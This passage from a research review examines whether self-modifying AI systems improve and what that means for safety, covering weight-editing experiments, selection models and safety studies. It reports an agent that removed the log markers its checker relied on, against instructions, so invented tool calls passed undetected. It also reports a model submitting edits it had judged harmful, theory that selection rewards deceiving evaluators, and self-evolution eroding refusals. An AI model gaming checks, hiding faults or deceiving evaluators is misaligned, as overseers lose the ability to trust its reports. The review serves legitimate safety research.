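Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra step. Before the model submitted an edit, a program outside the session tested it on 256 reserved practice problems. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

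| Session | Outside check | Decision | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit to check | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | +0.2 each | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be chance, while the gain in session 1 is indistinguishable from zero. If we count each withdrawal as no change, the average session improved the model by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. This is some evidence that the changes the model commits to are biased toward improvement.

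The drafts were much worse than the submissions. In sessions 3, 4 and 7, the model tested its own edits and rejected all of them. Together with the many harmful edits in the earlier session, this suggests that the average draft did not help and that the positive bias came from internal selection.

The outside check seems to have contributed little. It led the model to withdraw two edits, but both had measured effects close to zero, so submitting them would probably have left the average about the same. The check therefore doesn't explain why the best result rose from 1.1 to 6.6 points. Fan and colleagues also let the model test up to four edits side by side, told it to test the parts of each edit separately, and gave it an extra half hour. The 6.6 is the best of eight sessions, so it overstates the expected result of a single session.

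Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this rise isn't evidence that self-modification compounds. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones. Three unrelated edits would appear in increasing order of quality one time in six by chance.

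Eight sessions are also too few to rule out rare but severe failures. If one session in ten produced an edit that reduced accuracy to zero, the average effect would be clearly negative, because each such edit would lower accuracy by 57 points. Eight sessions would still have a 43% chance of including no such edit.

### What the successful edits changed

The edit from session 8 raised one kind of setting by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

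The share of held-out answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy. Most of the benefit probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. A higher token limit might therefore reduce the gain, though an edit that gets the same answers with fewer tokens would still save money.

The edit also made some answers worse. Of 3,920 answers, 182 were right only without the edit, compared with 439 that were right only with it. Some of these differences are noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. More importantly, the reported tests of these edits cover only mathematics. A summary that fades faster could plausibly make the model worse at recalling details from a long document, which a mathematics test wouldn't detect.

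### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. None of them improved itself.

The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit. About 90% of its attempts to run code failed, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model's edits were guesses, such as adding random noise to its weights. In all 17 of its comparisons, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding edits anyway, but withdrew them all at the end.

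The 9-billion-weight model also added noise, and it submitted the result even though it had concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect". Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy.

The 4-billion-weight model's edits were no better, but its decision to withdraw them limited the damage.

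Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve one's own weights emerges with scale. The results fit this conclusion, but each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit in the session with the same token limit as theirs. Its successful sessions had the shorter limit, which made tests faster and allowed more of them. We therefore can't tell how the smaller models would have done with more or faster tests, but they didn't act on the results they had, which suggests that such tests wouldn't have been enough.

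### Repairing a damaged copy

A healthy model may have no fault that a simple edit can fix, so failing to improve it does not necessarily show a lack of skill. To separate the two explanations, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupted.

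After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in every other matrix. The model then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others.

| Version of the copy | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Damaged | 0% |
| All 20 matrices changed, as submitted | 33.0% |
| Only the damaged matrix changed | 55.0% |
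| Only the other 19 changed | 0.5% |
| Never damaged | 58.5% |

The model found the right cause, but its unnecessary changes to undamaged matrices lowered the score by 22 points. It had compared its edits with a copy that got everything wrong, so even the worse repair looked like a success. When a parent scores zero, a test can show that an edit contains something useful but can easily fail to reveal harmful changes in the same edit.

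The repair removed the cause of the failure, and it also helped outside mathematics. On six sets of questions about images, which the model had not used in its tests, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

But this was a favourable case. Weaker noise had left the copy about as accurate as the original, so Fan and colleagues used noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights. Damage on that scale is easy to find with simple statistics. For example, a model that guesses slightly too often probably has no matrix that stands out so clearly.

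### One model editing another

Two weeks before Fan and colleagues' paper, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published a blog post describing how GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with fewer than a billion weights. The small model often repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, this had happened in 85 of its first 96 test answers.

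Astra could read and change the weights in Python and had practice problems and up to 50 rounds of trial runs. It traced the repetition to a direction in two layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's scores on three benchmarks rose sharply:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
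| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |

The gain on IFEval suggests that the edit did not improve mathematics by making everything else worse. But these results are for a final edit that followed many trial runs, so they don't show how good Astra's average draft was.

The gains are much larger than Fan and colleagues' mainly because the small model had a much larger fault. When Takehi and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeated itself, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to IT之家, they concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to using an ability but can't necessarily create one. The edits in Fan and colleagues' sessions also fit this description, since they mostly helped a model finish answers it could already work out.

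Editing a much weaker model also avoids some of the difficulty of self-modification. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and the fault was already known. Damaging the small model would not impair Astra's own judgement. Within one of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model's edits don't impair its judgement either, because it keeps running on its original weights. They could if each edited model ran the next session.

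Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra was probably able to do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, its edits may be less reliable for faults that nobody has studied.

### Training settings

SEAL's second experiment gives a *hit rate*, the share of proposed changes that succeed, for training choices that engineers normally make. Zweiger and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. For each puzzle, the model chose the settings for a brief round of training before it answered. It decided which altered copies of the examples, such as rotated grids, to add, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

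Researchers tested five proposed updates for each of eight new puzzles. Before reward training, 8 of the 40 (20%) led to the right answer, and afterward 29 did (72.5%). The model solved none of the puzzles without an update.

The 20% figure is how often the model's proposals succeeded without selection. However, the test was lenient because the model started with a score of zero, which no proposal could lower. Zweiger and colleagues also did not compare the proposals with random settings, so we can't tell whether the untrained model chose better than chance.

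The improvement to 72.5% is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of puzzles. But researchers had already found a single combination of settings that works well across ARC puzzles, and the model may have learned one good combination and used it for almost every puzzle. If so, reward training produced better proposals without making them more directed.

That human-designed combination succeeded on all eight puzzles, compared with 72.5% of the model's proposals. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that good human-designed settings could solve. The comparison also sets the final result of human research against the model's individual proposals. A fair comparison would count every combination the researchers tried along the way.

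### Training code and research ideas

Changes to training code are harder to assess because developers usually publish the final result and leave out failed attempts. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of training code is one such result.

The closest available count is from AIDE², which accepted 7 of 99 changes, but these were changes to a scaffold, not to weights or training code, and each had to beat the best agent so far. Changes to training code might succeed much more often if they only had to beat the original code.

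The rate at which AI agents complete research tasks doesn't measure how often the changes they test improve a model. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, and its agents already finish many research tasks on their own. But an agent asked to test whether a new way of ordering the training data helps completes its task if it runs the experiment correctly, even if it finds that the new order makes the model worse.

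Suppose agents try to test 100 ideas for improving a model. They complete 50 of the experiments, and five of those find a real improvement. The completion rate is 50%, but only 5% of all the ideas, or 10% of those properly tested, are known to help. A better agent could complete 90 experiments and find nine improvements without having better ideas. This would still speed up research, because testing ideas is a large part of the work, but the gain would come from faster selection.

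Noise can also inflate a hit rate. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect, and each child gets one training run. If developers know the parent's true average score and count every child that beats it as a hit, they will record about 50 hits, or about two if they require a margin of two standard deviations. A reported hit rate therefore means little without the size of the noise and the rule for counting a hit.

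Comparisons with human researchers have the same problem, and they also leave out the many ideas that people drop after a short discussion or quick calculation, before anyone would record an attempt. An AI system that runs every idea it has could easily look worse than a person who has the same ideas and tests only the best tenth. To compare them fairly, developers would need to give people and AI systems the same starting code and number of training runs, then count every change that each chose to test.

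## What does theory predict over many generations?

The experiments so far followed chains of at most 300 edits, and most were much shorter. Mathematical models can cover any number of generations, but they depend on an assumption about the quality of the changes. In a 2026 model, Harris allows changes of any quality and asks when selection will still raise performance. Lo and Zhao, in another model from the same year, assume that every change is a step in the right direction and ask how much this speeds up adaptation.

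### An endless tree of programs

Harris represents self-modification as an infinite tree. The first program is the root, each program branches into its possible successors, and no branch returns to an earlier program. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each successor. For example, a program might produce a faster version of itself 30% of the time and a broken one 70%. These probabilities follow from the program's code, and nobody sets them.

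People do control how much computing power each program gets for producing successors, and this amount is the program's *fitness*. It could depend on a benchmark score or on someone's opinion of the program. If yₘ is the amount of program m in the population, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m produces n, then the amount of program n in the next generation is

Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

where the sum runs over all programs m. So if the program above has a fitness of 2, ten units of it leave 20 units of successors, of which six are faster and 14 are broken.

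Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario, because humans impose the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, by contrast, selection comes from an open environment. Most of Harris's mathematics would apply to either, but people can choose better criteria only in a breeder scenario.

Harris uses a tree with only one branch to show that, in the model, capable programs need not design better and better successors. Each program has exactly one possible successor, and the fitnesses along the branch could be 1, ½, ¼ and so on forever. Fitness then falls towards zero without any randomness. Selection can't prevent the fall because only one kind of program exists at a time. In the Price equation, the selection term is always zero and the transmission term is always negative.

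Even an intelligent system might keep designing worse successors, because it may be unable to predict which designs are worse. Harris also points out that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards a better design.

### Why current fitness is a poor guide

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, A has 3 units of descendants after one generation and still 3 after ten, while B has 1 unit after one generation and 512 after ten.

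The *lineage exponent* measures this long-run success. If Z(s) is the total amount of a program's descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

which is the average factor by which the lineage grows in each generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The average here is a geometric mean, so a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, not 2.5, because it grows fourfold every two generations.

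Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". A very fit organism can lose to a less fit one if most of its mutant offspring are much worse. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this basic prediction. Harris calculates the effect for a bell-shaped fitness peak and random mutations. Suppose there are ten traits and two peaks. One peak has a height of 10 but is only as wide as the size of a typical mutation, while the other has a height of 1 and is ten times as wide. According to Harris's formula, a population on the tall peak eventually multiplies by about 0.08 per generation, compared with 0.61 on the low one.

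Something similar may happen with AI agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that edited themselves kept producing working children at a high rate, which He compares to the evolution of robustness against mutations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents is also a rough attempt to estimate something like a lineage exponent, because it rates each agent by the results of that agent and its descendants.

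A program's lineage exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because the descendant's own descendants also count towards the program's total. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any lineage whose exponent drops below the root's will eventually make up a negligible share of the population.

Selection can raise average fitness a great deal even if changes have no effect on average. In another of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit by the same amount. The first change raises or lowers fitness by ½, the second by ¼, the third by ⅛ and so on. The average fitness is 1 in the first two generations, then 1.25, 1.45 and 1.55, and it keeps rising towards 2, the highest value that any branch approaches. The average effect of a change is zero, so the entire rise comes from selection.

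### Two ways of keeping what works

Harris looks for conditions under which fitness must rise, since a good outcome in one example doesn't guarantee it in general. The weaker of his two conditions, *η-preservation*, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Programs meet this condition if, for example, each one proposes a copy of itself with probability η.

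This condition prevents a permanent collapse but doesn't ensure that fitness reaches its maximum. Suppose a program with a fitness of 10 copies itself 10% of the time and otherwise produces successors that don't work. One unit of this program leaves 10 units of successors, but only one of those is a copy, so the line holds steady. In general, η-preservation guarantees that the long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness is at least η times the highest reachable fitness.

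The average can also rise and fall forever. In Harris's counterexample, each program on a main line has a fitness of 1 and produces the next program on the line with probability η. Otherwise, its successor is on a side branch, with zero fitness if the parent is in an even generation and a moderate fitness, b, if the parent is in an odd one. Programs on a side branch produce a successor of the same fitness with probability η and otherwise one of zero fitness.

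If η and b are both 0.5, Harris's formulas imply that the population's average fitness settles into alternating between 0.4 and 0.625. It never approaches 1, although programs with a fitness of 1 are always present. The geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.625 is 0.5, which equals the guaranteed minimum.

The stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to produce a *locked* copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original but can produce only more locked copies. In the example with a fitness of 10, one unit of locked copies becomes 10 units, then 100, then 1,000, because no computing power goes to bad designs.

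Harris proves that if programs' fitness has an upper limit, η-locking makes the population's average fitness converge to it. To sketch the proof, suppose the limit is 10 and η is 0.1. Pick a threshold just below the limit, such as 9.5, and divide the population into two groups.

The first group contains all locked copies with a fitness above 9.5. They produce only copies of themselves, so the group multiplies by more than 9.5 in each generation. The second group contains everything else, and it can multiply by at most 9.5:

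- Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less leave at most 9.5 successors each.
- Unlocked programs with a higher fitness leave up to 10 successors each, but at least a tenth of those are locked copies, which belong to the first group. At most 9 remain in the second.

The first group therefore outgrows the second and eventually makes up almost the whole population. The same argument works for a threshold of 9.9 or 9.99, so average fitness must approach 10.

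The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes. If the best locked copies so far have a fitness of 9.8 and the rest of the population multiplies by 9.5 each generation, the locked copies need about 74 generations to increase tenfold relative to the rest.

### How far copying and selection can go

The proof does not require changes to be good on average. Suppose every unlocked program produces a locked copy 10% of the time, a successor that is 1 point fitter 1% of the time, and a successor with a fitness of 0 the remaining 89% of the time. For a program with a fitness of 5, the average change is a loss of 4.44 points. But if the highest reachable fitness is 10, the theorem implies that the population's average fitness will still converge to 10, because locked copies preserve the fitness already reached and selection makes the fittest programs more common.

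Researchers proved similar results for *genetic algorithms*, which search for good solutions by mutating and recombining a population of candidates. *Statistical and Computational Tradeoff in Genetic Algorithm-Based Estimation* (2017) describes a theorem by Rudolph: if a genetic algorithm always keeps the best solution found so far and mutation continues, the gap between that solution and the best possible one converges to zero with probability one. Random mutation is enough for this, but it can take extremely long. If only one string of 100 binary digits works and all the others score the same, random search typically needs around 10³⁰ tries.

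Harris's result has a similar weakness, because the model treats the population as infinitely divisible. In the example above, a program that starts with a fitness of 1 needs nine improvements in a row to reach 10, which has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. In the model, even that tiny fraction of the population exists and multiplies. If there were only a million programs, fitness would probably stop rising at 4 or 5, because by then almost every program would be either broken or a locked copy, which never improves.

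In a real system, copying and selection can protect progress already made, but how much further the system gets depends on how often its editor finds improvements.

The convergence result also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, the average can reach arbitrarily high values while most programs remain worthless. In one of Harris's examples, each program on a main line produces a locked copy with probability η, a vastly fitter successor with a small probability ε, and otherwise a successor with zero fitness. With η at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, almost 89% of the population can have zero fitness in every generation, yet the few programs that work are so fit that the average still goes to infinity. It is an open question whether the average can also keep returning to low values in such cases.

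### When deceiving evaluators pays

Fitness in this model means the computing power people allocate to a program, which may not match the program's usefulness. Harris proves that if expected usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, average usefulness converges to the expected usefulness at maximum fitness, which could be good or bad. The result doesn't cover cases in which one bad program can cause a catastrophe. If the share of bad programs falls to one in a million, a population of ten million would still contain about ten.

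To see what happens when people can be fooled, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deception

Capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under η-locking and limited fitness, total fitness, which is the sum of the two, converges to its maximum. This requires both to reach their own maximums, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can.

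For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 99 points and deception only 1. Capability will matter far more at first. But once almost all the surviving programs have close to 99 points for capability, differences in deception help determine which of them get more computing power. A small reward for deception therefore delays the result without changing it. As with capability, this doesn't require successors to be more deceptive than their parents on average.

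The proof depends on the assumption that the two parts are independent. If deceiving people took effort away from real tasks, the most deceptive programs might not be the fittest, and the proof would fail. Deception might also help a program in more than one way, for instance by hiding faults from the people who would fix them.

Harris tentatively recommends allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria, but they would not be selected specifically for deceiving human evaluators.

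### Three speeds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao study how fast a population reaches the end state that Harris's theorems describe. In their model, each member of the population chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds in each generation. For example, each plant might prepare for either a wet year or a dry one. All the plants get the same weather, and only those that prepared for it leave offspring.

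If 60% of years are wet, the population grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members prepare for a wet year. If they all did, the first dry year would kill them. When a share f prepares for wet years and the right share is p, the expected loss of growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the right share suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that keeps its old behaviour has a loss of 0.081, so it typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could. One member in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. The population can then adapt in three ways:

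- In *Darwinian* evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour. The better-adapted lineage grows faster and gradually replaces the other.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation, it closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and it passes this improvement on.
- In *agent-directed* evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also produces one or more variants of itself before learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, between zero and one half. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour.

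The table shows the average number of generations each mechanism needed in 200,000 simulations.

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. In Lo and Zhao's formula for this delay, each tenfold reduction in the behaviour's initial share adds about 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution can only spread a behaviour that someone already has. The 145 generations are therefore not an estimate of how long blind variation with selection would take. A self-modifying AI system with a mediocre editor and a good test is more like the agent-directed mechanism with many variants.

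The ranking also depends on how effective learning is. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution needs 223 generations to cut the loss to 1%, which is more than Darwinian evolution needs. A bias toward improvement can therefore exist but produce slower progress than selection.

Each additional variant helps, but less than the one before. Going from ten to twenty reduces the time only from 3.9 to about 3.7 generations, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. Producing and testing variants also takes resources. If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a generation of learning, an agent minimizes its total resource use with five variants. That number falls to two if learning closes 60% of the gap per generation, because less is left for the search to do.

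### What if changes can go the wrong way?

Lo and Zhao state that they assume every variant moves in the right direction. This assumption matters most when there is only one variant, because the evaluator then has nothing to choose between. The reduction from 22 generations to 6.2 is therefore entirely due to the assumed bias toward improvement.

Their formula for the speed of adaptation makes it possible to test how much depends on this. With n variants, each of which closes a share ρU of the gap, search increases the rate at which the loss shrinks by

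2 × E[−ln(1 − ρU*)]

where U* is the largest of n random draws of U, and ρ is the largest share that one variant can close, here 0.5. Lo and Zhao draw U from between 0 and 1. If the draws instead range from −1 to 1, half of the variants make the gap wider. If they range from −3 to 1, three quarters do. The first row below follows Lo and Zhao's assumption, and the other two are new calculations with the same formula, not results from their paper.

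| Increase in the rate from search | 1 variant | 2 variants | 5 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants help | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Half of them help | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| A quarter of them help | −0.64 | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

For comparison, learning alone gives a rate of 0.21. When half of the variants go the wrong way, the benefit of search falls by 85% with one variant and by 12% with ten. The time needed to cut the loss to 1% rises from 6.2 generations to about 17 with one variant, and from 3.9 generations to a little over four with ten.

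The 0.09 is also less of an improvement than it seems, because with draws from −1 to 1, a single variant leaves the gap the same size on average. The rate is still positive because it measures proportional changes. For example, halving the gap and then widening it by half leaves it at three quarters of its original size. But the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the average variant increases the loss by about 8% before learning. By the definition used throughout, these changes are slightly biased against improvement.

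In the last row, a single variant is so harmful that it outweighs the learning, and the loss grows. But picking the best of ten such variants increases the rate by 0.82, which is more than a single variant that is certain to help would increase it. Bias therefore matters most when there is little or no selection.

These figures assume a perfect evaluator. With a noisy one, the initial quality of the variants would matter more.

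In this model, the system has to adopt one of its new variants even if all of them are worse than the parent. If it could keep the parent instead, as a system with Harris's locked copies can, a single variant would increase the rate by 0.31 when half of the variants help and by 0.15 when a quarter do. Search could never do harm in that case, but the system would need to compare the variant with the parent reliably, which is again selection.

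The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits resemble the second row more than the first, since He found their average effect to be close to zero. The match is loose because an edit's effect on a benchmark doesn't translate directly into a share of some gap.

### Faster progress toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao model a misspecified target as an evaluator whose target differs from the best behaviour. The lineage then approaches the evaluator's target at the same long-run rate as it would approach the right one, but its true loss settles at a fixed amount.

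Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 and the lineage starts at 0.4. If the evaluator's target is 0.5, the true loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stops there. If the target is 0.3, the true loss rises to 0.192, more than twice its starting value, while the evaluator's score steadily improves. In both cases, more search only makes the lineage reach the evaluator's target sooner.

The population as a whole can still recover, because natural selection in the model depends on actual growth and ignores the evaluator's opinion. The small lineage that already had the right behaviour keeps it and eventually outgrows the other. But its advantage is only as large as the other lineage's remaining loss, so a nearly correct target takes longer to overcome than a very wrong one. If the right behaviour starts at one in 10,000, that lineage needs roughly 450 generations to make up half the population when the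 evaluator's target is 0.5, and about 1,800 when it is 0.55. (The cost of waiting is also smaller, since a target of 0.55 causes a loss of only about 0.005 per generation.)

This recovery requires a separate lineage that never followed the evaluator. A company that updates all copies of its AI system together might not have one. If every copy moves to the wrong target, no copy has better behaviour for selection to spread.

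Whether selection helps or harms depends on what it rewards. In Harris's model, a program's number of descendants depends on a score that deception can raise, so deceptive programs spread even if their designers rarely produce them. The problem in Lo and Zhao's model instead starts with the changes themselves, which aim at the wrong target, and selection by real results eventually corrects them.

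### What the models leave out

We can't use either model to determine whether real systems' changes are biased toward improvement, because the quality of the changes is an assumption in both. Harris's probabilities could describe a system that edits itself very well or very badly, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The models also differ in whether they allow recursive self-improvement. Lo and Zhao's model fixes the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator, so a better-adapted system is no better at improving itself. Lo and Zhao mention this limit and suggest that feedback from improved capabilities could speed up adaptation further. Harris's model allows such feedback, since a successor can have better odds than its parent of producing good successors. But it doesn't predict how often this happens or how fast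 the odds improve.

The tree model also assumes that programs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what other programs and people do, and that branches never merge. In practice, developers often combine code from several versions of a system, so a useful change in one branch can survive even if that branch dies out. Merging could make selection more effective than the model suggests, but it could also spread a hidden fault to many systems.

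In Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour is a single number with one best value, so every change moves it either towards or away from that value, and a change that helps now never blocks a better one later. Real changes affect many traits at once, so a realistic version of the third mechanism would have to allow harmful changes. The share of harmful changes would probably grow as the system approached its best behaviour, as in Fisher's geometric model.

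## How does the answer affect safety?

Suppose a company lets an AI system keep changing itself but stops testing the changes. If the changes aren't biased toward improvement, the system will keep changing but stop getting better. If they are, it will keep getting better at whatever the changes are aimed at, and the company will have lost its easiest way to influence that aim.

### When progress depends on the test

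If self-modifying AI systems improve only when their changes are tested and selected, whoever controls the test can slow improvement by testing fewer changes, stop it by testing none, or steer it by testing for something else. This control is limited because many good tests are public. An agent with enough computing power could, for example, use SWE-bench to select among its own variants.

The test is also a weak point, because selection favours anything that raises the score, including edits that exploit a mistake in the test. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a kind of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes produced fake tool calls. For example, it would write out a command to run a project's tests and an invented result in which every test passed, without running them.

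To detect invented tool use, the agent's program added special markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. A model that faked tool use tended to imitate the markers too, so a checker could search for them in the model's own text. On each of three tasks, an agent earned up to one point for a log without invented tool use. It could then earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model.

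The run lasted 150 rounds. One line of agents first improved the logging, then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the text, and reached a score of 1.67. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the original. The second edit replaced the marked log entries with a new format that had no markers, although the instructions prohibited changing them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could not detect them without the markers.

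The editor couldn't see the checking code, so this may have been an innocent attempt to tidy the log. Selection would have favored this agent over the honest one either way. If one edit in 200 disables a check by accident, there is a 53% chance that at least one of 150 edits will do so. Chance isn't the only cause, though, because Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking code. A more perceptive editor may therefore be harder to test.

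Because fixed tests also become outdated, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator takes over only after passing a check, independent of the evaluators, against known correct results. The system can then improve its own tests, but people still have to supply and protect that check.

### Why selection doesn't protect safety

An edit that is likely to improve performance can still affect safety almost at random. If an agent already refuses 99% of harmful requests, a random change can lower that figure much further than it can raise it. Random changes usually harm a working program for the same reason.

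Selecting for performance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the average edit lowers the refusal rate by 1 point, and an edit's effect on refusals is unrelated to its effect on the performance score. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten edits, that edit also lowers the refusal rate by 1 point on average.

Selection lowers the refusal rate further if edits that raise the score also tend to reduce refusals. Suppose the effects on refusals have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of −0.3 with the effects on the score. The highest-scoring of ten edits is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average score, so selection lowers the refusal rate by another 0.3 × 1.54 × 3, or about 1.4 points. The total loss is 2.4 points per round.

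Safety plausibly conflicts with task performance because an agent that asks for permission or declines a request finishes fewer tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that agents will lose their safety constraints for this reason unless the test includes safety. It also calculates that a loss of 1% per generation, which is easy to overlook, compounds to about 40% after 50 generations.

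### What experiments have found

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and wrote down strategies for later use. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds using ordinary programming exercises to improve a *workflow*, the series of steps in which a model writes and combines its answers.

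Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a memory of how they had completed harmless tasks. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models as they trained themselves with two different methods. Safety declined in all of these experiments:

| Self-modification | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
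| Strategies from fixing bugs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow improved on programming exercises | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o's memory of harmless web tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet's memory of harmless web tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
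| 500 steps of self-training | Requests refused in a safety test | 96–99% | 70–75% | *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then combined them into one. The combining step favored detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation. In one case, it selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

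Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, and harmful behaviour increased in all 21 comparisons when agents were given memories of earlier tasks. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as with no memories, so the longer prompt was not the cause. They concluded that the memories encouraged agents to act because they described how to complete tasks and never when to refuse one.

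Part of the increase reflects greater ability, though. In a benchmark of household tasks, some agents had been safe only because they failed, and between 18% and 39% of the responses that changed from safe to unsafe did so mainly because the memories had corrected the agent's output format.

The decline was uneven, unlike the steady 1% in the earlier calculation. In the self-training experiments, most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which refusals levelled off. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer service agent was stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. A developer extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted this.

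Simple remedies helped but did not restore the original level of safety. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from a model that had trained itself only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests.

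Shao and colleagues also report that agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they created a tool for one task and reused it in another. This is weaker evidence about self-modification because there is no comparable figure for agents that write new code each time. Those agents might make many of the same mistakes.

### Do performance gains make a system safer?

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured performance and safety in the same agents. They gave a simulated personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first worked on ordinary tasks and could change its instructions, memory handling or tools as it did so. It then attempted new tasks that it could complete without unsafe actions such as revealing medical details to an employer.

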